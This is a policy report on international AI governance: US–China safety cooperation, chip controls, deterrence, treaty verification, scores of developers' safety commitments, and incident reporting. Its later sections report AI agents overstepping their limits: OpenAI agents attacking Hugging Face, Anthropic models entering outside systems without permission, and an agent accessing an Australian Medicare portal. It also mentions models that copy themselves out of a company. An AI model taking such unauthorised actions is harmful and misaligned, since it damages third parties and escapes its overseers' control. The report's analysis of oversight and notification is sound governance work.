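Bucknall and colleagues assess joint safety research by asking whether it could do any of four things:

1. advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide
2. help a rival catch up or pull ahead
3. reveal sensitive information
4. give a rival an opening for sabotage or misuse

They apply these criteria to four areas of research. The examples and remedies in the table come from their discussion.

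| Area | Example | Main danger | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | A hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Develop the method openly and pay people to find flaws |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state bends the standard to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
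| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses the computers or plants a backdoor | Share testing software instead |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model | Test for false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the less risky areas, but they did not compare benefits. A joint test for biological weapons could be worth much more than a common definition of an incident, which may be safe to share because it reveals little. Still, their ranking suggests that the US–China dialogue might begin with officials comparing their procedures for testing models before release, without showing each other the test questions.

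How easily rival states can share safety technology also depends on its complexity. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how its locks against unauthorised nuclear launches worked. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Hatz reports research by Jeffrey Ding showing that more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and much more trust. AI safeguards may be closer to the complex kind, because an engineer often needs detailed knowledge of a model to make its safeguards work.

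Researchers cooperate more easily than governments. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of priorities for safety research, has contributors from Huawei, Fudan University and the Japanese AI safety institute. These contributors can agree on which problems matter but can't make commitments for their governments.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the limits again just before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent worked to set up the incident channel, while his department helped draft the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

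Supporters of limiting China's chip supply argue that it should slow Chinese developers, because frontier training needs so many chips. A bigger lead could also give American developers more time to work on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader uses a bigger lead this way when everyone's capability is public, but a real leader would not have to. The side that has fallen behind may also take more risks, as participants did in the race experiment.

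The controls have other drawbacks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November, the same month that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the United States will lose the leverage that Belfield's plan for a chip agreement depends on.

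Under the "Chips for Peace" proposal, according to Hatz, participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. Access to chips would give outsiders a reason to join, whereas the present controls offer China nothing for improving its safety rules. Critics object that a club of advanced countries would deepen global inequality, a complaint many have also made about the nuclear regime.

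Competition with China also encourages cooperation among other countries. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition, as an exchange of economic benefits based on shared interests in secure supply chains. Its members may coordinate closely without doing anything to make frontier models safer.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The argument for this position is that superintelligence could give one country a lasting military advantage, and that a less careful rival might build it first if the United States slowed down alone.

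This is a serious argument against a pause by one country. It is much weaker against a limit that both countries accept and can check, since neither would then gain an advantage. It also depends on the leader being able to keep its lead. Hatz summarises a study by the philosopher Toby Ord about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies penetrated the project despite its heavy security, and Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak as well and that rivals would stay close behind. If China can steal or copy an American model within months, racing may only give both countries a dangerous one sooner.

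The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Much depends on what each government believes about the other. In an assurance game, a Chinese official who hears an American president reject any outside control of AI has less reason to expect American restraint, and so less reason to support restraint in China.

### Proposals based on deterrence

Some researchers want states to rely on threats rather than trust. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that Hatz reviews, adapts the nuclear idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under the proposal, a state that saw a rival seeking dominance through superintelligence would sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack on its data centres. Since every state could expect this, none would try to gain dominance this way.

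Suppose country A would gain 10 from building superintelligence first and lose 20 if country B sabotaged its project. A should expect to lose by trying if the chance of sabotage is above one in three. But B must also be willing to attack. If B would lose 30 from A's success and 15 from a successful attack, mainly through the risk of war, B should attack only if it thinks A's project has a better than even chance of succeeding. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance that a superintelligence project will succeed.

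Deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty or inspectors, and both countries' data centres are already vulnerable. The main difficulty is deciding when to attack. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual and partly invisible from outside, so a government could strike too late or start a war over an ordinary training run. Sabotage might also fail if the developer kept copies of its model elsewhere.

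Another proposal in Hatz's review, by Seth Baum and colleagues, would have states threaten retaliation against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure. This conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on a threat of sabotage that becomes less believable as the threat of retaliation becomes more believable.

### What would a treaty have to verify?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Each government would need ways to:

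1. find the other's large data centres and count the advanced chips in them
2. check that those chips do only permitted work
3. look for chips and data centres that the other has not declared
4. confirm that a new model came from a declared training run
5. take a suspected breach to someone whose judgement both accept

Inspectors might not have long to find a hidden data centre. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and each chip carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time. A developer would reach the limit in about 290 days with 10,000 chips, or 29 days with 100,000, so an annual inspection could easily come too late. Inspectors would have a better chance if they had tracked the chips from the factory.

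Bucknall and colleagues say methods for monitoring chips are at an early stage, and warn that these would have to withstand physical tampering or have a backup, such as spot checks on chip shipments. Limits on the initial training run would also miss some progress. The World Internet Conference reports that later training, and extra computing power while a model is in use, have greatly improved performance on complex problems. A treaty might therefore have to cover how developers use their chips after the initial training run.

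Both governments also have political reasons to refuse. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. Better technology might meet part of China's objection, but not the American one, which is a matter of will. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. A chip monitor could similarly report the amount of computing without revealing the model.

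Developing such methods together would help, because neither side is likely to trust a device the other built alone. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests, and their work contributed to later arms control.

Chatham House expects serious international rules to come only after a crisis has made inaction worse than agreement. Hatz's review offers some support from nuclear history. Governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the years after Hiroshima, although the Baruch Plan for this failed. A crisis may lead governments to consider such proposals, but negotiators will need verification methods that already work.

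### Regime complex, network or rivalry?

| | Testing network | Council of Europe convention | US–China channel | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | The member institutes | The states that negotiated it | The two governments | The US government |
| What makes it binding? | Nothing; it publishes best practice | Ratification, once the treaty is in force | A political promise | American law |
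| Who checks? | Other institutes can repeat a test | The parties, from one another's reports | No published arrangement | American officials |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty | Diplomatic pressure | No set penalty | Fines or prison for exporters |
| Who is inside? | Nine countries and the EU | States that ratify, and the EU if it does | The United States and China | Companies that export the chips |

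The first three arrangements are cooperative. The chip controls are hierarchical for American exporters, who must obey them, but competitive between the United States and China, because China has not agreed to them and responds with its own controls.

Kerry and colleagues call global AI governance a distributed "network of networks", though they acknowledge that countries with shared interests will cooperate most deeply and that the United States and China have cooperated only tentatively. The term fits the testing institutes and the exchange of scientific evidence. "Regime complex" is more accurate for the institutions as a group, because the UN bodies, the summits, the convention and the testing network overlap and none has authority over the others.

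Each leading country's fear that the other will get ahead affects the pace of frontier development most, and neither term covers it. "Rivalry with channels" is therefore the best name for the whole arrangement, with the regime complex as one part of it. The name would no longer fit if the United States and China accepted a common limit on frontier development and let each other verify compliance.

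## How have these arrangements performed?

Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare developers' promises with what the companies later publish. The large American developers score best but still fall well short of full marks. The incidents of 2026 were a different kind of test, because people outside the company needed a warning.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had joined the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed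 on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

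The best result was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies got full marks automatically because they made no models that generate either.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to get two of the three points for protecting weights, so security does not require keeping every detail secret.

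The commitments were also vague, which made some points easy to earn. Companies had promised to protect children, for instance, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta that point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

One of the Seoul commitments, that each company publish a safety framework, is easy to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed had not done so. The eight included France's Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

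*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks that companies did publish. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company could keep its Seoul promise and still score badly, because the promise was much less detailed than the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To see what was already achievable, they calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

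The frameworks had similar weaknesses:

- Almost none described a way to find dangers that the company had not already listed.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.
- Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so this result warrants some caution.

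### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the grades with the two earlier sets of scores.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
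|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D- |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | F |

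The three columns measure different things, so a lower figure in a later column doesn't mean that a company got worse. The index's grades can be compared with those in its previous edition, from the winter of 2025. Between the two editions, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D to F.

In the Future of Life Institute's grading, every company did worst on preparing for AI that could threaten human survival, and none scored above D+. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

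The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, saying the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another gives credit for answering its survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, but each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed.

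### When documents and conduct differ

All three studies depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little will score too low and a careless one with a detailed policy too high. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The company had also dropped capability thresholds from the framework between the draft and the final version. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

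A published threshold may also be too high to catch a dangerous model. The SaferAI researchers gave credit for having a threshold but did not judge whether it was a good one.

Reviewers with access to the company could check more. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that companies translate vague commitments into controls, which are specific steps that a reviewer can test. For example, a promise to protect model weights might become a rule that two managers must approve every copy. The reviewer could then compare the approvals with the computer logs to see whether staff followed the rule, though the rule itself might still be weak.

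OpenAI's record shows that a good safety score may do little to predict the next failure. In its index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broad range of tests and worked with many outside testers. Axios reported the grades on 7 July, and OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face four days later. The institute had at least identified a relevant weakness, advising OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before using it widely, not afterwards.

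### Who had to be told about the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and *Fortune*'s coverage give the main dates. The table lists them alongside the arrangements that applied at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who was entitled to notice? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody yet, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible | No; Hugging Face had no warning |
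| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Nobody under the AI arrangements; general data-breach laws may have applied | Yes; the public knew within three days of the attack's end |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | Possibly the EU's AI Office; probably not California | Unclear, because such reports are not normally public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports | Nobody | Yes, but 37 days after OpenAI had traced the attack |

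The victim raised the alarm before OpenAI knew that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI's engineers had noticed unauthorised traffic in May, so a better internal check might have prevented the attack. A duty to notify cannot make up for a developer's failure to understand warning signs like these.

The most likely source of a legal duty to report the attack was the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which would have been 25 July if counted from the day OpenAI traced the attack. But it is uncertain whether the EU's rules covered an unreleased model, and the Commission could not enforce them until August. The AI Office sent OpenAI questions that month, which suggests that the office still needed information.

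California's law probably did not apply, because it defines an incident narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement did not extend to Hugging Face. The 2023 White House commitments included a general promise to share information about risks, but set no deadline and created no duty to tell a victim.

In its outside report, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which gave the public a measure of its scale from someone other than OpenAI. No law had required this investigation, and the White House Accord's promise of outside auditors came a month later. A report after six weeks can help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it comes too late to help a company stop an attack.

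Other developers have had similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and says that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Anthropic announced the first three of its cases on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest of these dated from April, so some of the affected organisations may not have known about them for months.

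### 84 days to tell Australia

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

None of the arrangements described earlier gave Australia a right to hear sooner. California's law and the EU's Code direct reports to Californian and European authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers companies. Australia belongs to the international network of testing institutes, but the network works on test methods and has no published duty to report incidents. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

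The agreements that followed in the autumn would not have helped much either. The White House Accord does not require companies to tell any government about an incident. Signatories of the Paris Call promised to share information about serious incidents, but Australia did not sign. Only the United States and China can use the channel between them. A middle-sized country therefore still depends on its own laws, its own security staff or a foreign company's goodwill.

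The 84 days include the time taken both to discover the access and to report it. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so a developer could take 81 days to notice an intrusion, report it three days later and meet a 72-hour deadline. To shorten the whole delay, a rule would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records of which systems the agents have accessed.

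### How prepared are governments?

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference published an assessment of whether governments in 24 countries could handle such cases. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then rated it in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, which cover six areas. They describe a country in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

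| Area | Ratings in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Staff, money and oversight for government's own AI governance | 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and detecting unusual behaviour | 6 of 24 |
| International coordination and training | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
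| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability, data and supply chains | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models | 5 of 24 |

Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries. Both were missing in the Medicare case. Governments did better at joining international bodies, which is easier to do before anything has gone wrong.

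The figure for incident reporting needs careful reading because a country with excellent rules and no incidents could not reach the top two tiers. Those tiers required an official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling at least one AI incident since 2024. The figure also covers only rules that mention AI, which leaves out general cybersecurity law that may well apply to an AI agent that breaks into a company.

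The assessment has other limits. It relies on public information, so "no" means the researchers found no evidence. It counts the same EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy. The sample has 13 high-income countries and only three from the two lowest income groups. The assessment also leaves out military AI.

Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The writers came from Chinese institutions and from the Beijing-based conference. The experts and contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, which are subject to some of the rules.

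Some of the same people worked on the other studies. Zeng was one of the seven experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index, and two of SaferAI's researchers contributed to the country assessment. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies by entirely separate teams would be.

### The coordination gap

Mengesha argues that failures like these happen because developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what companies and governments should do together if prevention fails. Even if safeguards stop 99% of dangerous failures, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent failures gets through.

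Other dangerous industries prepare for crises by agreeing in advance who must be told, using procedures that work together, and keeping a standing place to meet. Without these preparations, people have their first serious conversation in the middle of a crisis. Hugging Face and OpenAI, for example, were investigating the same attack from opposite ends, but neither knew this for the first few days.

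Mengesha's remedy is the Scenario Response Registry, the system of filed emergency plans introduced earlier. It would work roughly like this:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside the company.
2. Developers, infrastructure operators and the other participants file their plans in a standard, time-stamped form.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
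4. Participants rehearse the scenarios, and the panel revises them after exercises and real incidents.

Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts. The scenarios could be open to everyone while the plans remained confidential.

In the Hugging Face case, it would have helped if every developer had planned to check its own agents within 24 hours of any report of a large automated attack. OpenAI might then have found the cause on 17 July instead of 20 July. A second plan could have named a contact at each company for victims to call. Neither plan would have prevented the attack, which was over before Hugging Face disclosed it.

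The proposal faces several objections, and Mengesha answers some of them:

| Objection | His answer | How convincing is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals won't reveal sensitive plans | Give different participants different levels of access | Fairly, for plans about whom to call; less so for plans that reveal capabilities |
| A registry with few members is useless | Start with willing countries or companies and expand | Partly; two members can help each other, but the careless may stay out |
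| Nobody can force companies to follow their plans | An imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later | Only if the imperfect system does no harm |

The last answer is the weakest, because Mengesha concedes elsewhere that a registry could create false confidence. A company might file an impressive plan without the staff to carry it out, and a government might relax as a result. Regular exercises would reveal some of these plans. He also accepts that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or that companies or officials might influence the choice to suit themselves.

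Forfeitable bonds would help enforce the plans. But someone would have to decide whether the agreed trigger had occurred, and a company that failed to notice an escaped agent could truthfully say it knew of no trigger. The registry would therefore work best alongside outside monitoring. Nobody has tried such a registry yet, so the case for it rests on experience in other fields.

### Can the evidence show which pattern works best?

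The evidence doesn't yet support a ranking of cooperative, hierarchical and competitive arrangements. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other companies, but cooperation may not explain the gap. The Forum admits only frontier developers with a record of safety work, and they might have scored well without it. Membership also directly helped companies earn one of the 30 points, because it counted as a way to share information about risks, but that point accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the gap.

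The effect of the commitments themselves is similarly hard to measure. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues could not tell how many practices existed only because of the commitments.

The laws are too new for a fair comparison. The Commission gained its enforcement powers after all three scoring studies had stopped collecting evidence, so Mistral's F is weak evidence against European regulation. California's law had been in force for only five months. Companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and the law is a plausible reason. In the same period they weakened their promises to pause, which the Californian law permits. This fits the view that companies respond to what a law requires, but a few months of overlapping events can't establish it. International bodies are often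 even newer. According to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization only in July 2026.

Counting incidents would not show how well these arrangements have performed, because most of what the public knows comes from the companies. A developer that has four incidents and discloses them all will look less safe than one that has ten and discloses none. Anthropic's four cases therefore don't show that it controls its models less well than a developer that has reported nothing.

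When several arrangements apply to the same developer, it is especially hard to tell which one led to a success. In July 2026 OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code, belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, was subject to California's law and had its own safety policy. If it had warned Hugging Face in time, any of these might have been the reason. A missing duty is easier to identify, because one case is enough to show that no AI-specific arrangement entitled Hugging Face or Australia to a prompt warning.

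Better evidence may come after 1 January 2027, when New York and Illinois begin requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Researchers could compare how long developers took to report incidents before and after that date. They would need to know when developers discovered each incident and when they reported it, but companies often publish only one of those dates.
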